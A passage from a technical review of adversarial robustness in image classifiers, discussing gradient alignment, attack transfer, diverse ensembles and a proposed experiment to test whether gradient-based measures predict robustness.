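| Perpendicular | 95.1, 94.6 | 11.7, 13.3 | 2.3, 2.2 |
| Parallel | 86.3, 88.3 | 72.0, 74.1 | 69.6, 68.7 |
| Antiparallel | 86.9, 85.9 | 43.5, 48.7 | 45.6, 49.3 |

Perpendicular gradients cut transfer by more than half under the iterative attack, and parallel gradients more than doubled it. With antiparallel gradients, attacks transferred more often than between untreated networks, and about ten times as often under Carlini–Wagner. This contradicts the first-order prediction that no attack should transfer, since a step that lowers one network's confidence in the correct class should raise the other's.

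### Why did opposite gradients fail?

Adam and colleagues suggest that attacks transferred because the gradients were not opposite enough, with a mean cosine of −0.892 in the attacked pairs, but this can explain only a small part of the transfer. No cosine is below −1, so if a share $q$ of the images had a cosine of zero or more, the mean would be at least $-(1-q)$. Since the mean was −0.892, $q$ was at most 10.8%. On the other images, a small step along one network's gradient would still have made the other network more confident. A sign step can behave differently if a few pixels dominate the gradient, but the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't use sign steps and transferred just as often.

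Their other suggestion is that the attack overshoots, with the partner's confidence rising to a peak and then falling. The rise must eventually slow or stop, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the partner gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and its gradient has norm 1, the first-order prediction can hold for a distance of at most 0.01.

Suppose the losses of networks $A$ and $B$ along one direction $t$ are $(t-0.1)^2$ and $(t+0.1)^2$. At the image, $t=0$, their gradients are opposite, at −0.2 and 0.2. An attack on $A$ moves towards negative $t$. The loss of $B$ falls from 0.01 to zero at $t=-0.1$, then rises to 0.81 at $t=-1$, where the loss of $A$ is 1.21. The first-order prediction for $B$ at that point is −0.19, although this loss cannot be negative.

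Opposite gradients lie along the same line, so both networks in the example are sensitive to changes in the image along that line. That may be why antiparallel pairs did worse than untreated ones. If the loss of $B$ depended only on a direction perpendicular to $t$, moving the image any distance along $t$ would not change that loss.

The attack's budget was large enough for it to overshoot. Adam and colleagues call their budget of 1.0 "unconventionally large" but don't give the scale of the pixel values or the number of steps. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget covers the whole range, so the attacker could replace any digit with any other. If they standardised the pixels, which for MNIST usually means dividing by about 0.31, the budget is about 31% of the range, close to a common MNIST budget of 0.3.

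There was little reason to expect a linear approximation to hold on either scale. The paper's derivation assumes a gradient norm of about 1. Because the $\ell_1$ norm is at least as large as the $\ell_2$ norm, a sign attack with a budget of 1.0 would, under the damage formula, lower the correct class's probability by at least 1, its entire range.

The Carlini–Wagner results suggest that the large budget may not fully explain the transfer. That attack searches for a short perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. It transferred far less often than the iterative attack between untreated networks, but about as often between antiparallel ones. Adam and colleagues don't report the length of its perturbations. Repeating the iterative attack at a series of smaller budgets would test the overshoot explanation, which predicts almost no transfer until the attack passes the peak.

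### Unequal gradient norms

In a separate experiment, Adam and colleagues varied the gradient norms instead of the angle. In each pair, they trained one network to have a gradient norm of 0.1 and the other a norm between 0.5 and 7, starting both from the same random weights. The table gives the transfer rate of the iterative attack in percent, averaged over ten pairs.

| Norm of the steeper network | Smoother to steeper | Steeper to smoother |
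|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| 1 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 27.8 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 76.8 | 14.3 |

Transfer became more asymmetric as the difference in norm grew. A quadratic curve in the steeper network's norm fit the declining rate with $R^2=0.93$. A quadratic can fit almost any smooth decline across only five norms, so this result is better evidence that the relation is strong than that it is quadratic.

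Adam and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the norms, but the first-order transfer formula doesn't quite predict this pattern. In that formula, transfer depends on the target's gradient norm but not the surrogate's. When attacks went from the steeper network to the smoother one, the target's norm was always 0.1 and only the surrogate changed, yet transfer fell from 82% to 14%. In the other direction, the target's norm grew 14-fold and transfer barely changed.

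The formula could fit both columns if the gradients also became less aligned as their norms moved apart. A steeper target would then make up for the poorer alignment in one direction but not in the other. Adam and colleagues left the cosine out of this analysis because it is the same in both directions, so their results can't separate the effect of norm from that of alignment.

### One perturbation against both networks

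Adam and colleagues propose a detector made of two networks that flags any image on which they disagree. This works only if an attacker can't fool both networks at once. They point out that perpendicular gradients don't prevent this, because the attacker can move along the average of the two gradients and lower both networks' confidence.

They estimate that this doubles the size of the perturbation, but under an $\ell_2$ budget the increase is smaller. If the two gradients are perpendicular and both have length $G$, a step of length one along their average changes each output by $G/\sqrt2$, so the perturbation needs to be 1.41 times as long as it would for one network. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker may not need a larger perturbation. Suppose one network responds only to the left half of the image and the other only to the right half. Their gradients are perpendicular, but the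 attacker can change every pixel by $\epsilon$ and do the maximum first-order damage to both.

The same geometry limits what dissimilar gradients can do for an ensemble, a set of networks that classify an image by averaging their outputs. Suppose $N$ networks have equal margins, margin gradients of length $G$, and a cosine of $c$ between every two of those gradients. The averaged margin is unchanged, and its gradient has length

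$$G\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}} .$$

Lowering the cosine from 0.21, the value for untreated pairs, to 0 increases the first-order adversarial distance by 10% for a pair and by 36% for an ensemble of five networks. These gains would be modest even if the networks were perfectly linear.

### Ensembles trained to disagree about directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty on gradient similarity to the training of whole ensembles. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

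$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the input gradients of two members. It is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two members, which is harder to minimise directly. They replaced ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, because the zeros that ordinary ReLUs put into the gradients stopped the penalty from training the networks well.

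The penalty helped considerably against transferred attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked an ensemble of five ResNet-20s for CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made on a separately trained ensemble of the same design. At a budget of 0.03, or 7.7/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 8.6% to 67.7% under a ten-step attack, and from 10.2% to 50.0% under a version with momentum, which averages the gradients from successive steps. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At three times the budget, the momentum attack reduced the penalized ensemble's accuracy to 11.7%.

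The experiments did not include direct attacks on the ensemble. An attacker with access to the ensemble can treat it as one network and differentiate its averaged output. The similarity of the members' gradients then affects the attack only by changing the length of the combined gradient.

### A bound that includes curvature

*TRS* (2021) argues that perpendicular gradients alone can't limit transfer, because two decision boundaries can run very close together even if the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. The paper proves an upper bound on transfer that also depends on the gradients' size and on how fast they change. For a targeted attack on networks $F$ and $G$ with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, it is

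$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\epsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's target class before the attack. $B$ is the largest gradient norm and $\bar S$ the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients, both taken over all inputs and labels. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. In words, transfer is rare if both networks fit clean images well, their losses are neither steep nor sharply curved, their gradients point in different directions, and the budget is small.

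The proof uses the fact that one perturbation can't align fully with two gradients that point in different directions. To succeed, the attack must make the target class's loss lower than the correct class's in both networks. It can lower the first loss and raise the second, each by at most $\epsilon B$ to first order, and curvature can add up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ to each change. The direction closest to both networks' gradients lies halfway between them, where its cosine with each is $\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}$. In at least one network, the losses therefore change by less than the maximum. The attack can fool that network only if the network's loss on the clean image was already high, which is rare when its average loss is low.

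The cosine has little effect in this formula. The factor multiplying $\epsilon B$ is 2 for identical gradient directions and 1.71 for perpendicular ones, a reduction of 15%, whereas halving the largest gradient norm halves the whole term. If the loss is curved enough, $\beta\epsilon^2$ exceeds the rest of the denominator and the theorem gives no limit at any cosine. A companion theorem gives a lower bound on transfer, which rises with gradient similarity and loosens as curvature grows.

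The bound shows which quantities matter but can't certify a typical network. Its constants are worst cases over all inputs, while training controls the cosine only at the training images. A ReLU network has no finite $\beta$, because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. $\ell_{\min}$ is useful only if the minimum excludes images that already resemble the target class, because their loss is close to zero.

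### Direct attacks on diverse ensembles

The training method in *TRS*, Transferability Reduced Smooth training, penalises the absolute value of the cosine together with

$$\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\big),$$

the largest gradients that a PGD search can find within a distance $r$ of the image. The absolute value discourages opposite gradients, which the paper expects to make the networks contradict each other. The experiment with antiparallel pairs provides another reason to avoid them.

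The paper compares this method with GAL and two simpler versions of its own penalty. It also tests DVERGE, a 2020 method that uses adversarial training to make the ensemble members rely on different non-robust features, meaning patterns that help classification but that small perturbations can alter. The table shows percent accuracy under direct attacks on MNIST ensembles. The last column uses adaptive PGD with cross-entropy, a component of AutoAttack.

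| Training | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.15 | Adaptive PGD, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 35.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cosine penalty only | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine and gradient norm at the image | 91.2 | 73.4 | 30.2 | 25.4 |
| DVERGE | 95.8 | 69.2 | 28.8 | 26.1 |
| TRS | 95.6 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 82.8 |

Lowering the cosine between gradients alone gave some protection against a single-step attack but none against 50-step PGD. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm at the image raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1 from zero to 73.4%, so the size of the gradient mattered far more than the angle. At 0.15, that network's accuracy fell to 30.2%, while the network trained for small gradients throughout the neighbourhood had 85.1% accuracy. The effects of the angle between gradients, the gradient norm at the image and the gradient norm nearby are hard to tell apart under FGSM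 at 0.1, where the networks trained for the last two scored within five points of each other.

Much of the TRS ensemble's robustness probably comes from making each member robust by itself. Small gradients throughout a region limit the effect of any attack within it, whether or not the members differ. According to the paper, the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty, although both were important.

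The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10. Under 50-step PGD with a budget of 0.02 (5.1/255), the TRS ensemble had 15.1% accuracy, DVERGE 10.5% and GAL 0.6%. Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy at the larger budget of 8/255.

Even these figures may be too high. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) reported that the strongest attacks then in use "sizeably" overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences. It describes these defences as trained to minimise transfer between their members, which is also the aim of GAL, DVERGE and TRS. One difficulty is that an ensemble can misclassify an image that most of its members classify correctly, as when three members have margins of 1, 1 and −3, which average −0.33. An attack that tries to fool every member therefore solves a harder problem than necessary. Yu and colleagues' attack changes the weight of each member's gradient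 as it proceeds.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes newer ensemble defences that don't rely on diversity alone. Some add adversarial training against publicly available networks, and others combine faster, weaker attacks with a penalty that makes the members' internal representations differ.

### Matching a robust network's gradients

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) used only clean images to train a student network to match the input gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. The student's loss combined cross-entropy, the squared difference between the two networks' gradients, and a term from a discriminator, a separate network trained to distinguish the teacher's gradients from the student's. This last term was lower when the discriminator misclassified the student's gradients as the teacher's.

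One teacher had been trained on MNIST and another on Tiny-ImageNet, so Chan and colleagues first retrained each teacher's last layer on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 pixels wide, so they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images for that teacher, either by standard interpolation or with a learned filter. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255 for students and comparison networks of the same design. The column headings give the number of PGD steps.

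| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 67.8 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned filter | 93.2 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, interpolation | 88.7 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 56.2 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The best student had 43.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 95% of the accuracy that PGD training achieved. Each epoch of its training took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a student with a CIFAR-10 teacher had 21.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 23.5% for PGD training.

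The two students with the highest FGSM accuracy look much less robust under longer attacks. The accuracy of the student that used the learned filter fell from 65.0% to 18.7% and was still falling between 50 and 100 steps. The MNIST teacher's student beat PGD training by almost ten points at 10 steps but lost 13 points between 10 and 20 steps. Its accuracy at 100 steps could be far below 43.5%.

The MNIST teacher also makes it doubtful that the student simply inherited robustness. After its last layer was retrained, this teacher classified 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and only 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Chan and colleagues suggest that a teacher can resist changes to its predictions even if many of them are wrong, but the attack changed almost all of this teacher's correct predictions. The student may have benefited from smaller or less noisy gradients, whatever their source. The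 paper's theory doesn't settle this, because matching gradients passes on only an upper limit on first-order robustness, which a fragile network can also satisfy.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, matching the gradients image by image with a squared-difference term gave little robustness on its own. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 3.9% with this term alone, 16.0% with only the discriminator, and 21.7% with both. The squared-difference term may have been too weak to have much effect alone, since clean accuracy without the discriminator stayed at 78.4%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

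The students' reported results cover FGSM and PGD attacks, so stronger attacks might lower their accuracy further. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested JARN-AT1, a related defence that trains a network's input gradients to resemble the image. An attack that treats the two scores in the margin separately lowered JARN-AT1's accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best competing attack did. A similar drop would still leave the best student with most of its 43% accuracy.

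## What experiment would settle the question?

Researchers would train several hundred networks, varying architecture and training method independently. They would compute first-order measures at unperturbed test images, then check how well the measures predict the smallest perturbation that a strong multi-step attack needs to succeed. To be useful, a measure would have to predict this better than a single FGSM step does, including on kinds of network not used to fit the prediction.

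The closest existing study is *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight settings, including the architecture, the training method, and whether the training attack took one step or ten. They mainly studied the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but they also report how each measure correlates with robust accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD at 8/255. For the norm of the input gradient, Kendall's correlation was −0.17. The network with the smaller gradient was more robust, as first-order theory predicts, in only about 58% of pairs.

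This weak result doesn't settle the question. Kim and colleagues computed the gradients on training images, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients can shrink on training images while growing on test images. Kim and colleagues also used the gradient of the loss, which depends on the network's confidence. Their grid implies that 192 of the networks had ordinary training, and such networks usually have almost no accuracy left under attacks of size 8/255. All the networks were ResNets, and the study had no single-step attack as a baseline.

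### The networks

The experiment would compare networks trained in six ways: ordinary training, an input-gradient penalty, a Jacobian penalty, curvature regularisation, FGSM training and PGD training. These would cover the main ways in which gradients can fail to predict robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness (2020)* compared a similar mix, including gradient-regularised and locally linear networks, but Kim and colleagues note that its conclusions are based on fewer than 20 networks.

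Each method needs to be run at several strengths, because a correlation within one method means little if all its networks are about equally robust. Six methods, five strengths, four architectures and five random seeds would give $6\times5\times4\times5=600$ networks. Ordinary training has no strength to vary, so the experiment can vary weight decay and data augmentation instead. The architectures could be a ResNet with ReLUs, the same ResNet with a smooth activation, a VGG network and a small vision transformer. The smooth activation matters because the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues failed to train a ReLU network properly.

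The seeds show how much robustness varies by chance between networks with the same recipe. The main analysis should average over seeds and treat the 120 recipes as the data points, because five networks with the same recipe aren't five independent tests of the measure. For FGSM training, the researchers should also save the weights shortly before and after catastrophic overfitting, which would give closely matched pairs of networks with very different robustness.

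The experiment should also vary the optimiser, at least in part of the grid. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods (2023)* reports smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent than for those trained by two adaptive methods, across all its datasets and architectures. If each training method used a different optimiser, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the optimiser.

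### The measures

The main first-order measure should be the DeepFool ratio of margin to gradient norm, computed from the logits so that rescaling them has no effect. A second candidate is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian divided by the network's average margin, which is also unaffected by rescaling. The experiment should also include the raw gradient and Jacobian norms for comparison with earlier work.

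*Position (2025)*, a paper on the related problem of predicting how well networks generalise, argues that measures should respect the invariances of the networks they describe. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public collection of robust networks, provides a practical example. It found that some robust networks with a smooth activation function had unusually high sensitivity in their middle layers, but after normalisation all the robust networks had sensitivities of the same order of magnitude at every layer.

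Three baselines would show whether the first-order measures add anything:

- clean accuracy
- the average margin, which uses no derivatives
- the FGSM distance, meaning the smallest budget at which one gradient step changes the class

The FGSM distance needs one gradient per image and one forward pass per budget, so it takes little more computation than the DeepFool ratio. If it better predicts the result of a long attack, there is little reason to use the ratio.

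The logit margin could be a strong baseline for ranking images within a network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free (2024)* found correlations of up to 0.86 between an image's logit margin and its distance from the decision boundary in adversarially trained networks, although two of the networks had weaker correlations. A gradient measure therefore has to improve on the margin for the same correctly classified images.

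Measuring linearisation error and gradient alignment would show whether the first-order predictions fail on the networks with the most curvature.

### The attacks and the outcome

The attacks should take 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps at each of 12 $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. Each attack should run once from the original image and four times from random points. In every multi-step run, the steps should add up to at least $2\epsilon$ per pixel. The steps in the PGD attack of Jung and colleagues add up to less than that. Their formula also targets the class the network rates least likely, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

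These runs would need $188\times12\times5=11{,}280$ gradients per image. For 1,000 test images, that is about 11 million gradients per network, roughly as many as an ordinary 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Anyone with enough compute to train the networks could therefore run the attacks.

The experiment would check the PGD results with AutoAttack and a separate run of Square Attack at several perturbation budgets. If either attack finds a closer adversarial example than PGD did, the analysis should use the shorter distance. The sample should include networks with masked gradients, because a useful measure has to work on them or at least fail in a way that users can detect.

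The main outcome should be each network's median adversarial distance, estimated from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. This measure can distinguish networks whose robust accuracies are all near zero. On a late-2020 version of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, for example, an ordinary network had 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a network trained with a Jacobian-based method had 0.26%, but their adversarial distances could still differ several-fold. The median should cover only correctly classified images. Because a network could then raise its median by misclassifying difficult images, a second analysis should use only images that nearly all the networks classify correctly.

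A distance alone can't show how prediction changes with the budget. For that, the researchers can measure the largest fractional fall in the margin $m$,

$$F_\epsilon(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{m(x)-m(x+\delta)}{m(x)} .$$

The predicted class changes when $F_\epsilon$ exceeds 1, but the margin can keep falling after that, so fragile networks don't all get the same score. Rescaling the logits doesn't change $F_\epsilon$. In a linear network with two classes, $F_\epsilon$ equals $\epsilon/\hat\Delta$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the DeepFool ratio.

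### A strong correlation that tells us nothing new

The correlation across all 600 networks could be misleading. The table shows an invented example with 12 networks, four from each of three training methods. Distances are in units of 1/255.

| Training method | Gradient norms | Median adversarial distances, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2.2, 2.0, 2.3, 2.1 |
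| PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6.4, 6.8, 6.2, 6.6 |

Across all 12 networks, the linear correlation between gradient norm and distance is −0.91. Kendall's correlation is −0.73, because all 48 pairs of networks from different training methods are in the predicted order. Within each method, only three of the six pairs are in the predicted order, and both correlations are exactly zero. The gradient norm can therefore be used to tell which method trained a network, which the designer already knew, but it doesn't help in choosing between two networks trained the same way.

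There is a similar pattern in Kim and colleagues' data. When two networks differed only in whether the training attack used one step or ten, the one with the smaller gradient was more robust in about 87% of comparisons. Among networks trained with the same number of attack steps, the correlation between gradient norm and robust accuracy averaged 0.04. Catastrophic overfitting may explain part of this, if it left many of the single-step networks with large gradients and little robustness.

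Pooling networks with different architectures can also hide a real relation. Kim and colleagues tested a measure based on the size of the weights, which took values of roughly 50 to 100 in one architecture and 140 to 200 in another. Its correlation with the gap between training and test robustness was 0.18 over all the networks but averaged 0.37 within an architecture. The analysis should therefore report the correlation over all networks, within each training method, and within each combination of method and architecture.

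### Controls and held-out families

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third can explain. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between $a$ and $b$, then the partial correlation between a measure $a$ and the adversarial distance $b$, given the margin $c$, is

$$r_{ab\cdot c}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}} .$$

Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with the distance and 0.7 with the margin, and the margin has a correlation of 0.8 with the distance. The partial correlation between the measure and the distance, controlling for the margin, is only 0.09, so the measure adds almost nothing to the margin as a predictor. Using ranks instead of raw values would reduce the influence of a few extreme networks. Controlling for clean accuracy instead of the margin would show whether a measure merely identifies the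 more accurate networks. The DeepFool ratio contains the margin, so controlling for the margin shows what the gradient contributes.

A designer needs predictions for new networks, but correlations only describe networks that the researchers have already attacked. The researchers should therefore fit the relation between measure and distance on five training methods, predict the distances for the sixth, and repeat this, leaving out each method in turn. They should do the same with architectures. A random split like that of Lukasik and colleagues would be too easy a test, because it leaves networks very similar to the test networks in the training data.

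The worst result across the held-out groups matters more than the average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization (2020)* tested whether each of 24 measures of generalisation predicted the direction of change in every experimental setting. None did, although some looked good on average.

### Pairs of networks

The data points for Jacobian similarity are pairs of networks, and pairs that share a network are not independent. Four networks from each training method would give 24 networks and 276 pairs, with each network in 23 of the pairs. One network with unusual gradients would lower all 23 of its similarities. If attacks also transferred poorly to and from that network, its pairs would look like 23 separate pieces of evidence that similarity predicts transfer, even though they all depend on the same network.

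A matrix permutation test, often called a Mantel test, accounts for this by shuffling networks instead of pairs:

1. Put the similarities in one table and the transfer results in another, with a row and a column for each network. Leave out the diagonal, where a network would be paired with itself.
2. Compute the correlation between matching entries of the two tables.
3. Shuffle the network labels of one table, moving each network's row and column together, and compute the correlation again.
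4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the original one.

Shuffling the network labels in one table changes which results they are matched with in the other table, but keeps each network's results together, so an unusual network stays unusual. Four networks can be relabeled in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%. Shuffling the six pairs of networks as if they were independent would allow 720 orders and a p-value as low as 0.14%.

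The problem in the invented example can also occur here. Two PGD-trained networks may have similar gradients, and attacks may transfer well between them for reasons unrelated to that similarity. Shuffling labels only among networks with the same training method would preserve the differences between training methods. With six groups of four networks, this leaves about 191 million relabellings, more than enough for the test.

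The outcome for each pair should be the rise in the target's loss under the transferred attack, divided by the rise under a direct attack with the same $\ell_2$ budget. This division removes much of the effect of the target's fragility. The first-order transfer formula equates the ratio with the cosine, so the experiment can test whether the cosine predicts the amount of transfer in addition to how the pairs rank. All perturbations should have the same $\ell_2$ length, because Mao and colleagues found that longer ones transferred better.

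### Similarity along the attack path

The researchers should record the cosine at the clean image and after every step of the surrogate's attack. Comparing the clean-image cosine with measurements from the whole path can easily be unfair, because with small steps, the path's cosines and gradient norms determine the rise in the target's loss almost exactly. A measure that combines them therefore matches the outcome by construction.

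Averaging over only the first part of the path is more informative. Suppose the attack takes 50 steps. If the average cosine over the first five steps predicts transfer much better than the cosine at the clean image, a measure that needs slightly more computation may be enough. If prediction improves only when the average covers most of the attack, measuring similarity can't replace running the attack.

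### Results for and against prediction

The researchers should publish their criteria before attacking any networks, because with so many measures, budgets and subgroups to choose from, they could easily find a good correlation afterwards. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they account for sampling error. Each training method has 20 recipes, and if a measure were unrelated to robustness, Kendall's correlation over 20 independent points would have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

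The experiment would support prediction if the measure's correlation with robustness were at least 0.5 within every training method, which means ordering at least 75% of pairs correctly, and had the sign that first-order theory predicts. The measure should also predict robustness with a smaller error than the FGSM distance does on every held-out training method and architecture, and keep a clear partial correlation with robustness after controlling for clean accuracy and margin.

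Correlations below 0.2 within most methods would count against the measure, even if the pooled correlation was strong. So would predicting robustness no better than the FGSM distance does. Results between these limits would support using the measure to discard the most fragile candidates, but not to choose among the rest.

To count as a predictor of transfer, the cosine at the clean image would have to pass the permutation test within training methods and predict the share of damage on held-out networks better than the average share does. If it passes at small budgets but increasingly overstates transfer as the attack moves away from the image, the result would support the idea that the gradients drift apart.

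The pattern across budgets and steps can also show why a measure fails. Curvature should disturb the ranking more at larger budgets if the networks differ in curvature. For each explanation, the table gives the predicted correlation between a first-order measure and the attack result.

| Explanation | As the budget grows | As the number of steps grows | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Falls, even for the fractional fall in margin | Falls at large budgets, hardly changes at small ones, and levels off once the attack converges | The largest errors occur on networks with high linearisation error |
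| Floor in robust accuracy | Falls for robust accuracy, but not for the fractional fall in margin | Falls for robust accuracy as fewer images survive | The decline disappears without the networks near zero |
| Gradient masking | May be weak at every budget | May hardly change | Square Attack finds closer adversarial examples than PGD |
| Weak attack | No fixed pattern | Still changes between 50 and 100 steps | Extra restarts change the ranking of the networks |

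Curvature would be the wrong explanation if the correlation between sensitivity and robustness were just as weak at a perturbation size of 0.25/255 as at 8/255, or just as weak for one-step attacks as for 100-step attacks. It would also be wrong if sensitivity predicted robustness as badly for networks with almost no linearisation error as for the others. More than one explanation can be right, so the researchers should run all four checks.

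### What existing resources already allow

The robustness data for NAS-Bench-201 allow a first test without any new attacks. Jung and colleagues report accuracy at seven budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255 for each multi-step attack and for Square Attack, which is enough to estimate a median adversarial distance for each of the 6,466 designs. For example, a network with 94% accuracy on clean images, 60% at 0.5/255 and 20% at 1/255 would have a median distance of about 0.66/255, where its accuracy falls to half the clean value. Correlating these distances with the published Jacobian norms would show whether the breakdown at large budgets was a floor effect.

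The files contain accuracies, average confidences and confusion matrices, but not the outcome for each image, so researchers can't use them to find which images a measure predicts well or to control for each image's margin. The files also cover only one training scheme and one step count per attack. To compute DeepFool ratios or vary the number of steps, researchers would have to return to the trained networks.

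RobustBench distributes trained networks, so researchers can compute new measures and run new attacks on them. Kim and colleagues used more than 100 of its networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but lacked details of how some were trained, such as whether training stopped early. The collection also over-represents successful defences. On the late-2020 leaderboard, 33 of the 45 CIFAR-10 networks had between 40% and 66% accuracy at 8/255. RobustBench is therefore a poor substitute for the 600-network grid, but it is a good final test because other people designed the networks for their own purposes.

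The RobustBench collection is usable but no longer changes often. A September 2025 record of its code repository, which had not been archived, lists the last change on 31 March 2025 and the latest package release on 11 April 2025. A later copy of the record, apparently from early 2026, still lists the last change as 11 months earlier. The collection may therefore lack networks with recent defences, which researchers would need to collect separately.

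Kim and colleagues have also released their training code, tools and pretrained networks. Recomputing the gradient measures on test images, with a correction for the scale of the logits, would show how much of their weak correlation came from the way they were measured. The experiment still requires new training runs for the gradient-penalised and curvature-regularised networks, and for the checkpoints before and after catastrophic overfitting.
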